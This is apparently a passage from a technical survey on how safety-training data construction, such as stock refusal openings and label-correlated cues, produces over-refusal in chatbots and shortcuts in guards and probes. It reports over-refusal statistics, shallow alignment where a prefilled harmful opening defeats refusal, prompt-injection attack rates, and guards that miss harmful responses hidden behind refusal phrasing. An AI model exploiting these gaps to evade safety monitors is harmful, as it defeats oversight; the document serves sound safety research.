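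*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests whether an AI auditor can predict any surprising behaviour that fine-tuning on a dataset would cause. The auditor reads prompts and responses from the dataset, and a judge model compares its prediction with the behaviour that the data actually instilled. The auditor is told that some datasets cause no notable change, so it has to decide whether a pattern matters as well as find one.

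## Fixed refusal wording in the training responses

Developers construct responses as well as prompts, and they often take the refusals from a short list. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a safety dataset that pairs every harmful prompt with one of 20 refusals, chosen at random so that the model doesn't overfit to a single pattern. At least three of the 20 start with "I'm sorry, but I'm not". *Safe Transformer* (2026) also picks its refusals at random from a list of templates, such as "I can't do that."

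### One phrase and a rule for when to use it

In SFT, each token of the training response adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a stock refusal has ten tokens, and before safety training the model gives the first a probability of 2% and each of the other nine 90%. The later tokens are more likely because an apology is easy to predict once it has started. The first token then adds 3.9 to the loss, and the other nine together add 0.9.

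Once a model has learned the fixed refusal phrase, it mostly has to learn when to start it. If all the refusals open the same way, this is a single yes-or-no decision, which the model can make using any cue that predicts the label. It never has to produce a word that depends on what is wrong with the request.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model is already almost certain of the later tokens, early tokens get most of the change in both SFT and DPO, because the later tokens' gradients are tiny at the start of training. Real refusals fit this assumption only loosely. In two Llama models without safety training, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 50%. A token at 50% still adds 0.7 to the loss, and a long refusal can have hundreds of such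 tokens. Much of that loss probably comes from choosing between equivalent words, which has little to do with whether to refuse. The proof therefore describes a fixed template better than refusals written separately for each prompt.

A rule this simple shouldn't take many examples to learn. In their paper on over-refusal, Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training mix was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. But a model that already recognised harm from pre-training might also need few examples.

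### A few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models of the time usually began their refusals with the same few words. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The base versions of Llama and Gemma had no safety training. When every response was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A developer could therefore get most of the measured safety by training only the opening of each response.

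To see whether real safety training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version, one token at a time, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log( π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) )

Here x is a harmful instruction, y_<k is the part of a harmful answer before token k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives them 98% and 2% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chat model gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 55% and 45%, it is about 0.005.

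The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Safety training had changed how the models began a response but had barely changed how they would continue a harmful one. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*.

Qi and colleagues give two reasons for the shallowness. In SFT, people write the example responses, and nobody naturally writes a refusal that starts by giving the harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, harmful openings hardly ever occur, so the training can't penalise what would follow them. Both reasons would apply even if the refusals varied in wording. Their experiment with base models shows that a stock opening is enough to produce safe behaviour, but they didn't vary the wording in training, so they can't say how much the fixed wording contributed to the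 shallowness.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" varied where the refusal starts by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses to 256 harmful instructions. Half the time, the response was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. After fine-tuning, the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens rose substantially. When a response was started with five harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The share of its ordinary answers that a judge preferred to an older model's fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

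### Later work on depth

How far into a response safety training takes effect seems to depend on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting the DPO data in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, summed over the whole response. Average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, so the effect extended beyond the opening.

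*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before making a decision. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision changed the safety of the reply to match, in both directions. A single point in the text still strongly influences the reply, but the model now reaches it after writing something about the request.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching the same base models to refuse: plain SFT, SFT on responses in which a chain of reasoning comes before the safety decision, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. The table shows how often the models refused harmless prompts from XSTest.

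| Training | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Plain SFT | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Reasoning lowered over-refusal in all three models without making them less safe. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 4% to 8% of the time with reasoning and 7% to 34% with plain SFT. These results fit the idea that a stock opening encourages a model to decide too early.

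The comparison has weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, which could miss refusals worded unusually. Gemma's accuracy on exam questions was also lower with reasoning, at 40% to 44% instead of 53% to 55%. ORPO is harder to compare because it needs pairs of responses, so its training set only partly matched the others. The measurements were also somewhat unstable, with 18 of 256 harmless prompts changing from refused to answered between two runs of the same ORPO model.

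The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts was more similar between SFT and ORPO than between either of them and SFT with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved all three of their goals: spreading refusal over many components, keeping it separate from general ability, and leaving it correctable by small edits. They studied depth as the spread of refusal across a network's components, which is different from how far refusal extends into a response.

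A model whose refusals are shallow may still recognise harm. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), harmfulness becomes easier to detect in a model's activations as a harmful response gets longer, when the activations are read at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that some models form a broad representation of morality in pre-training, but that whether they refuse depends on a small harm feature and hardly at all on the rest.

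### Separating the refusal from the reason

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the wording directly. They divided each refusal into a *statement*, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a *rationale*, which explains what is wrong with the request. In the dataset they used, 1,922 of 2,163 responses had both parts, with the statement first.

A language model rewrote 256 of these responses into several versions with as few other changes as possible. Kim and Kim mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned four base models on each mixture. XSTest and OKTest include harmless prompts that look harmful, and the table shows how many of these the models answered.

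| Safety responses in training | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 46% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Statement, then rationale | 40% | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Rationale, then statement | 56% | 60% | 55% | 63% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 45% | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One of 15 statements, then rationale | 55% | 63% | 48% | 55% |
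| Rationale only | 65% | 76% | 68% | 71% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 75% | 84% | 73% | 76% |

Removing the fixed refusal statement led the model to answer 20 to 25 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. The prompts and explanations stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the statement causes over-refusal. Moving the statement to the end of the response gave part of the same gain, which fits the idea that the opening matters most. Naming the action helped further. For a request about counterfeit money, "Counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

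Leaving out the statement made the models only slightly less safe. Models trained on rationales alone complied with 0% to 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 3% to 6% of those in MaliciousInstruct. With the statement in front, the rates were 1% to 2% and 0% to 3%. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses instead, the two versions differed by at most three percentage points, in no consistent direction. Across four sets of harder requests, including jailbreaks, the average rates were 13% to 20% without the statement and 14% to 21% with it. Models trained on rationales that named the action complied with slightly more of the MaliciousInstruct requests, at 5% to 8%.

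Kim and Kim describe the effect on general ability as negligible, and the averages over six benchmarks mostly support that. But Qwen's accuracy on school arithmetic was 69% with rationales alone and 76% with the statement included.

Response length doesn't explain the results. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its opening sentence, which made the responses about as long as the statements, and the Llama model still answered 69% of the harmless prompts. Rationale-only training also ranked above the other two main versions for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and for safety sets up to eight times as large.

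The benefit also appeared without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in a base model's prompt and removed the statements from the refusals among them. Llama then answered 83% of the harmless prompts, up from 59%. So some of the over-refusal may come from imitating a visible pattern.

### The phrase as a marker

Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the rationales made every model answer a smaller share of harmless prompts, even though the phrase doesn't express a refusal. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one Llama model trained this way thanked the user for asking and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty. The phrase opened every safety response in the training set, so it marked those responses as reliably as an apology would have. A fixed opening can therefore cause over-refusal whatever it means, although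 the effect was much smaller in Qwen than in Mistral.

Varying the statement helped less than removing it, and it did not help every model. Gemma answered no more of the harmless prompts when trained on 15 different statements than when trained on the original ones. Mistral answered more of them, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from at most 1% to about 10%. Choosing at random from a list of templates, as in the datasets at the start of this section, may therefore be only a partial remedy.

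Kim and Kim also measured the entropy of each model's first response token, where 0 means the token is certain. For harmful prompts, Llama's entropy was 0.04 with the statement in training and 1.11 without it. For harmless prompts that look harmful, it was 0.25 with the statement and 0.84 without it. Llama's opening was thus nearly fixed after training with the statement, even for many of the harmless prompts, which it should have treated differently from the harmful ones.

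Their last experiment tied the refusal statement to one of five words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". For each word, they trained a version in which only the responses to prompts containing that word, about 51 of the 256, began with the statement. The other responses had rationales alone. They then asked each version 50 harmless questions per word.

The models learned both the statement and the word that triggers it. When the statement was paired with "shoot", Llama answered 72% of the harmless questions about shooting, such as those about photographs or football, compared with 88% to 90% when it was paired with one of the other words. Some drops were less specific to the paired word. Llama's answers to the "money" questions fell from 60% to 42% when the statement was paired with a different word, and to 36% when it was paired with "money". With 50 questions per word, that six-point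 difference is three questions. But for all 20 combinations of model and word, the version that paired the statement with that word answered the fewest of that word's questions or tied for the fewest, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

These were small experiments on base models, and commercial chatbots go through much more training. Some developers have also moved away from refusal as the training target. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but safe-completion training for GPT-5 Thinking, which focuses on whether the content of a response is safe. The uniform openings of Llama 2 and Gemma may not be typical of models trained this way.

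### Refusals in the training data of guards

The training data for a guard that judges responses can contain the same stock refusal phrases. Feng and colleagues counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train.

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
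| No refusal, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

Most of these labels are probably correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. The imbalance arises because developers often use safety-trained models to generate the unharmful responses and models without safety training to generate the harmful ones. A guard that labeled every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of the WildGuardMix examples and 93% of those in GR-Train. Guards trained on such data can wrongly treat refusal language as evidence that a response is safe.

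Aegis2, another dataset for guard models, includes 5,200 added safe responses written by a Gemma model. Besides refusing, these responses explain the possible harm, offer a different kind of help or steer the conversation elsewhere, so the label "unharmful" goes with many kinds of wording. But they don't supply the missing combination, a response that contains both a refusal and harmful content.

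Feng and colleagues measured how often refusal language made a guard overlook a harmful response. The rates were 16.0% to 37.7% for three guards trained on the two audited datasets, and 4.9% and 5.6% for two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. This fits the counts, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the guards differ in base model, size, training data and output format, and nobody retrained one of them on a balanced version of its own data. Size seems to matter by itself, because the smaller guard in a family was usually more vulnerable. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had a rate of 6.0%, close to those of the Aegis2 pair, but its training data is undisclosed, so nobody outside its developer can check why.

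### Switching off part of a guard

Feng and colleagues also repaired seven guards without retraining their weights. Their method, *sparse complementary masking*, sorts a guard's attention heads and neurons into two groups. The first must reproduce the guard's normal verdicts by itself, and the second must reproduce its mistakes about refusal language. A penalty keeps the second group small, and the researchers then switch it off permanently. The disabled group contained 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

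The repair reduced the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%. The search for components used only refusal language at the start of responses, but the repair also worked when that language appeared elsewhere in the response and on other datasets. Average F1 for detecting harm barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0. The guards that also label refusals could still recognise them, so the components behind the mistake are at least partly separate from those that identify a refusal.

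Some drawbacks don't show up in the averages. The smallest LlamaGuard caught 77% of harmful responses, up from 64%, but its F1 fell slightly, which means the share of its flags that were correct dropped from about 70% to 56%. Part of its improvement may come from flagging more responses overall. One of the guards trained on GR-Train still failed 11.7% of the time. It also matters a great deal which components are switched off. When the researchers switched off only neurons in WildGuard, the failures at the start of responses disappeared, but F1 fell from 75.9 to 41.6.

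### Who writes the responses

Even responses that contain no refusals also carry the style of whoever wrote them. In Meta-SecAlign, the defence against prompt injection that varies the injection's position, Chen and colleagues kept the training inputs the same and changed only the source of the responses.

| Source of the training responses | AgentDojo tasks completed | Attacks on AgentDojo | Attacks on SEP |
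|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |

The undefended Llama generates its own training responses. Its answer to the user's task without the injection is the preferred response, and its answer to the injected instruction alone is the rejected one. It doesn't need to resist injections to do this, because it never receives the two instructions together.

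The model trained on GPT-5's high-quality responses completed 26 fewer tasks out of 97 than the one trained on its own responses, and injections in SEP succeeded nine times as often against it, so response quality can't fully explain the results. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the unfamiliar style of GPT-5's responses, which the model has to learn while also learning what to ignore.

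The same writer supplied both responses in each pair, so style doesn't distinguish them and isn't a shortcut in the way that a refusal phrase is. The damage is a side effect of imitating another model. It was hardly visible in the exam scores, with MMLU between 85.8% and 85.9% for all three sources.

Training a model on its own responses wouldn't fix stock refusals. If a chatbot already opens 96% of its refusals the same way, the refusals it writes for its training data will mostly open that way too.

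## Testing whether a model recognises harm or the construction

Developers can use four tests to check whether a model relies on construction artifacts, listed from the weakest evidence about the model to the strongest.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-only classifier | The data gives away its labels | Whether the model uses the cue |
| Minimal pairs | The model reacts to one change | How that compares with its reaction to other changes |
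| Crossed design | How strongly it reacts to the cue and to harm | Cues that nobody thought to vary |
| Held-out construction method | Whether it still works when many cues change at once | Which change caused a drop |

### Predicting the label without the request

In the stitched dataset described earlier, harmless household requests follow gardening articles and harmful requests sit inside news reports. A developer could delete the request from every example and train a simple classifier on the remaining filler, headings and length. If the data had no artifacts, the classifier would be right about 50% of the time, because nothing left in the examples would indicate the label, but on this dataset it would be right every time. Giving it one cue at a time would then show which cues reveal the label. Hypothesis-only baselines for natural language inference work the same way.

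*Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes such a test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark with one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. A classifier given only six surface features of each answer, and not the question, distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy.

A cue-only baseline can also show that a strong result has a simple explanation. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on conversations that gave the chatbot a persona. On average, the probes beat the comparison method by 0.204 in AUROC. But for Llama, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe beat length in only one of the four model families. In another of the paper's test sets, the item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels.

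The results are harder to interpret when the classifier sees the request. *Baszta* compares a neural safety classifier with one that only counts words and character sequences. The neural classifier scored 0.911 on validation data and 0.496 on an outside test set, while the counting classifier scored 0.868 and 0.462. Vocabulary alone can therefore achieve most of the neural classifier's performance, but some of that vocabulary, such as threats, is a legitimate sign of harm.

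Tests that withhold part of an exchange raise the same difficulty. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), classifiers judged exchanges without the chatbot's response. Only 3.6% of the exchanges were harmful, but one classifier caught 61.0% of those, and 46.5% of the exchanges it flagged were harmful. It wasn't necessarily relying on an artifact, since a dangerous prompt does make a harmful exchange more likely.

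### Minimal pairs

A developer can test the model itself with minimal pairs, which differ only in a cue or only in the harm. Feng and colleagues changed only a cue when they put an apology before harmful responses.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) used six datasets with up to a million training examples each. For one of them, Claude rewrote harmful requests from 31 public sources and gave each a harmless twin. For example, a request for a printer that makes "passable twenty pound notes" became harmless when Claude replaced "twenty pound" with "stage money".

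They built these datasets because many public ones were too small or too easy. On some public datasets, a probe scored almost perfectly after 32 labelled examples. On their own pairs of true and false statements, a probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 examples to get halfway from chance to its best possible score, and a probe on the largest needed about 240. If a probe does almost perfectly after a few dozen examples, the developer should check whether the labels are readable from the wording.

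Writing the data in pairs doesn't remove every cue. Wu and Wei kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side of a pair, and told the writing model to use them on the other side. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. Editing reduced the difference to 7,377, or 1.4% of all pairs. Their filters could also create cues, because they rejected harmful requests that contained "steal" or "hack" but allowed those words in the harmless twins.

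In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues used a similar method to find out why their probes failed on new data. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, which had been nearly perfect on the original test data, flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites of two datasets to change their sentence patterns, and the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%.

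This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. The exact rates are less certain, because GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and some rewrites may have been nonsense. The rephrased versions may also have looked more like the ordinary instructions in the training data.

### Crossing harm with the cue

Wang and colleagues tested their probes on harmful prompts with their usual phrasing, and on harmless prompts with and without that phrasing. They didn't report results for rephrased harmful prompts, so it isn't clear how well the probes could detect harm without the usual phrasing.

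A *crossed design* tests all four combinations. Suppose a developer puts harmful and harmless requests into news reports, which accompanied harmful requests in training, and into other documents. These are invented refusal rates for a chatbot:

| Request | With the cue (news report) | Without the cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98% | 61% | 37 points |
| Harmless | 47% | 3% | 44 points |
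| Effect of harm | 51 points | 58 points | |

The average effects are:

Cue: [(98 − 61) + (47 − 3)] / 2 = 40.5 points

Harm: [(98 − 47) + (61 − 3)] / 2 = 54.5 points

The chatbot does respond to harm, but placing a request in a news report affects refusals about three quarters as much. If a test included only harmful requests in news reports and harmless requests in other documents, the chatbot would refuse 98% of the first group and 3% of the second. The 95-point gap is the sum of the two effects, but the developer would probably attribute all of it to harm.

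The two combinations missing from that test show whether harm or the cue has the larger effect. The chatbot refuses 61% of harmful requests without the cue and 47% of harmless requests with it. This 14-point gap equals the difference between the average effects of harm and the cue. With 200 separate prompts for each combination, the standard error would be about 2.6 points for each average effect and about 4.9 points for the difference, so the developer could be fairly confident that harm matters more.

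The cue has nearly the same effect on harmful and harmless requests when measured in odds (the number of refusals for each answer). It multiplies the odds of refusal by about 31 for harmful requests and 29 for harmless ones. The refusal rate rises slightly less for harmful requests, by 37 percentage points instead of 44, but it can't exceed 100%, which limits the increase for requests that the chatbot already tends to refuse.

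The design works only for cues that are unrelated to harm, such as position or filler. The developer also has to know which cue to vary. Automated searches such as SURF can suggest candidates.

### Why a benchmark can hide the shortcut

If the same script makes the training data and the benchmark, the benchmark contains mostly the combinations on which the shortcut works. With the invented rates above, the chatbot would respond correctly to 98% of the harmful requests and 97% of the harmless ones, for an average of 97.5%. If the benchmark had all four combinations in equal numbers, the chatbot would be right only 77% of the time. If every harmful request lacked the cue and every harmless one had it, the chatbot would be right 57% of the time.

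Adding more examples from the same script would make the 97.5% more precise without making it a better guide to real use.

Duplication can also make a benchmark misleading. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that safety datasets overuse a few alarming cues, which leads to substantial duplication. As a result, a method that handles one harmful idea well gets credit for it many times, especially in a small dataset. Suppose 350 of a benchmark's 500 harmful requests are variations on ten ideas. A model that refused only those 350 would score 70%, though the other 150 requests might cover far more kinds of harm.

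A model can do well by remembering requests if the same ones appear in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues found this overlap in their earlier test data, and in a follow-up study they kept all versions of a request on the same side of the split. This prevents memorisation from inflating the score, but it doesn't remove a cue that all the requests share.

### Holding out a method of construction

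A stronger test uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training, such as another developer's pipeline or real users. If the model relied on artifacts that the new data lacks, its performance should fall. The new source must supply both harmful and harmless examples.

On two harmful datasets left out of training, the probes of Wang and colleagues caught between 0% and 43% of the requests. Some of these misses might have come from a threshold that was too high, since a probe can score harmful requests above harmless ones and still flag too few of them. But the probe that caught nothing in HarmBench flagged about 10% of the harmless requests in Dolly. A high threshold alone can't explain why it flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

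Other probes have transferred better to unfamiliar data. In their follow-up study, Li and colleagues tested probes for harmful requests on data from an outside source and got AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, while a word-counting classifier got 0.607. The probes must have used more than the vocabulary the word counter had learned. Fomin's probes also still ranked prompts fairly well on datasets left out of training. However, AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe can score well even if its threshold is in the wrong place.

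In a much larger test, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to detect cyber misuse from the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that works as an agent. The synthetic data came from an automated system that tried to get agents to do harmful tasks. In some conversations, the agent's tools ran in a real, isolated computer environment. In others, a language model made up the tools' outputs, which takes fewer resources but can produce outputs that contradict earlier events.

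The table uses the same test conversations to compare probes trained with and without data from the test condition. The score is a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data → test data | Test condition in training | Not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools → executable tools | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| Executable tools → simulated tools | 0.947 | 0.948 |
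| DeepSeek conversations → Beam conversations | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| Direct requests → adversarial requests | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| All synthetic data → deployment and vendor data | 0.836 | 0.698 |

Training on simulated tools lowered the score on executable tools by only 0.012, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.025 to a gain of 0.001. The probe therefore can't have depended much on oddities in the simulated tool results. But the simulated training data contained both harmful and harmless conversations, so simulation didn't predict the label, and learning it as a shortcut would have helped little. The rest of the pipeline also stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't test for shortcuts there.

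Testing on data from outside the synthetic pipeline made a much bigger difference. A probe trained only on synthetic conversations scored 0.937 on new conversations from the same pipeline but 0.698 on conversations from deployment and outside vendors. Mixing deployment and vendor conversations into the training data raised the score on outside data to 0.836 and lowered the score on synthetic data by 0.007. The mixed training set was slightly smaller, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. A developer who tested only on synthetic data would have concluded that the mixture was slightly worse.

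As with Fomin's probes, the lower score could come from a shortcut or from kinds of misuse that the training data lacked. Separating these explanations would require matching the kinds of misuse in the two sources and then changing one construction cue at a time.

The same language-model workflow also labelled all the training and test data. If it made consistent mistakes, the probe could learn them and the test would count them as correct. Alfano and colleagues inspected passages from harmful conversations that the workflow had labelled harmless but the probe had flagged, and many seemed to be harmful. People would need to label some of the test data independently to measure the effect of these mistakes.

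A probe can classify whole conversations well and still be poor at locating the harm in them. In one experiment, a probe trained with one label per conversation scored 0.958 at identifying harmful conversations but only 0.641 at identifying the harmful requests within them. A probe trained with a label for each passage scored 0.947 and 0.900 on the same two tasks. The first probe may have used other features of the conversation, or its training may never have required it to locate the harm.

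The final probe, trained on the mixed data, also raised few false alarms on coding sessions from real users. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions at a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The test contained no harmful sessions, so it did not measure how often the probe misses harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A chatbot that refuses harmless requests because of a cue may still recognise that they are harmless. When Wang and colleagues asked three chatbots directly whether prompts were harmful, the chatbots were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on two datasets where probes on the same models had failed. They didn't report this test on the harmless rewrites, so the same phrasing might have misled the chatbots there.

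In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that a chat system adds. They used harmful and harmless instructions, some of which the model refused and others it accepted.

Even when the model accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones, its activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. The researchers calculated two directions in the activations, one from harmless to harmful and the other from accepted to refused. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

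Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations could make the model refuse a harmless request, so that experiment couldn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

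In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal, because the model has still answered it. The experiment may therefore show that the refusal direction produces negative words, not that it makes the model decline. One of the researchers accepted that the direction may work in this shallow way and said it was an open question whether models represent declining as a separate concept.

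The objection weakens the claim about refusal more than the claim that the two directions differ. In the researchers' example of a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that represented harmfulness should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

Later work supports the separation but suggests it is less simple. *HARC* (2026) finds that the similarity between the two directions varies from layer to layer, and reports similar results in five model families. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites evidence that refusal has several directions for different categories of request. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) separately measures, across 23 languages, whether harm is readable from the activations and whether that information affects refusal. It attributes failures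 in languages with little training data to what the model does with the information.

These directions can contain construction artifacts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) calculates its refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for 450 prompts from Alpaca from the average for 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench. Any consistent difference between the two datasets besides harm, such as sentence form, would end up in the direction. Testing the direction on harmful and harmless requests with the same wording and layout would show how much of it concerns harm.

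Recognising a harmful request is also a different task from predicting an unsafe response. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each, both using Llama's activations from before it responded. For a request to depict domestic violence, the first probe gave a harm score of 0.998 and the second gave an unsafe-response score of 0.069. Llama refused the request, so both were right. Among harmful requests alone, the second probe predicted which would get unsafe responses with an AUROC of 0.973, so it must have been using something other than the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

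### Counting refusals and judging safety

The results of all these tests depend on how the developer scores the responses. A chatbot can answer a harmful request safely, for example by explaining the danger without giving instructions. If the developer only counts refusals, that answer would be scored as a failure, though a safety judge should accept it.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four open chatbots on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. One evaluator checked whether each response complied with the request, and Llama Guard 3 checked whether the response was harmful.

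The chatbots fine-tuned on ordinary instructions generally had higher compliance rates than harmfulness rates, so some responses complied without being harmful. The smallest Llama model even complied more often overall between the first and fifth passes over the training data while its harmfulness rate fell. A developer could conclude that this training had made the model less safe or safer, depending on which measure they used.

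A safety judge can misclassify incoherent responses as unsafe. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered harmful prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these responses unsafe. For one Qwen model, the measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such increases to a loss of ability that the judge scores as a loss of safety. They recommend also measuring how coherent the responses are.

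The results also depended on the benchmark. After training on school arithmetic, the larger Llama model became less harmful on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails prompts. A weak baseline can also make a detector look better than it is. Li and colleagues found that their earlier probes outperformed a program that searched for refusal phrases by 0.385 AUROC. Compared with the best safety judge for each task, the probes led by only 0.018 at detecting harmful requests and trailed by 0.010 at predicting unsafe responses.

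A developer can avoid some of this confusion by recording refusals, safe answers, unsafe answers and incoherent responses separately. Suppose 100 harmful requests produce 60 refusals, 28 safe answers, 7 unsafe answers and 5 incoherent responses. Only 7 responses are unsafe, but counting every non-refusal as a failure would give 40 failures, and using a judge that labels incoherent responses as harmful would give 12.

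## Changing the data and the training

A developer who finds that a model relies on a construction artifact can rebuild the data, change how the model trains on it, or train the model towards something other than refusal. Only some of these repairs work if the developer doesn't yet know which cue is responsible.

| Repair | What the developer needs beforehand | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising or balancing | The name of the cue | Cues nobody thought of |
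| Counterfactual pairs | An editor who changes the harm and nothing else | Editing leaves its own traces |
| Group-robust training | The cue's value in every training example | Data without exceptions to the cue |
| Retraining the last layer | A small set in which the cue doesn't predict the label | Models that never learned to recognise harm |
| Filtering out easy examples | Nothing about the cue | Data without exceptions to the cue |
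| Data or reasoning based on a written policy | A statement of what is allowed and forbidden | Artifacts in the new data |

### Breaking a known correlation

In the earlier worked example, a script put the request last in 950 of 1,000 harmful texts and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones. A developer who still has the script can make it choose each position at random, which removes the correlation and keeps all 2,000 examples. Without the script, the developer can balance the data by discarding examples, but keeping 50 from each of the four combinations of harm and position leaves only 200.

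Meta-SecAlign makes this kind of repair by varying the position of injections. Trigger-matched data and SafeStyle instead add the combinations that the original data lacked. Each of the three affects only the cue it targets, so randomising position does not correct a difference in spelling.

### Editing an example into its opposite

In counterfactual editing, an editor changes only what determines a text's label, so every other feature of the text appears once with each label. The method therefore doesn't require a list of cues.

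Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa, keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified about 80% of the original test reviews but only 51% of the revised ones, no better than guessing. When the training data also included revised reviews, it scored 84% on the original test reviews and 87% on the revised ones. Words like "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the verdict because the workers had left them in place when they reversed it.

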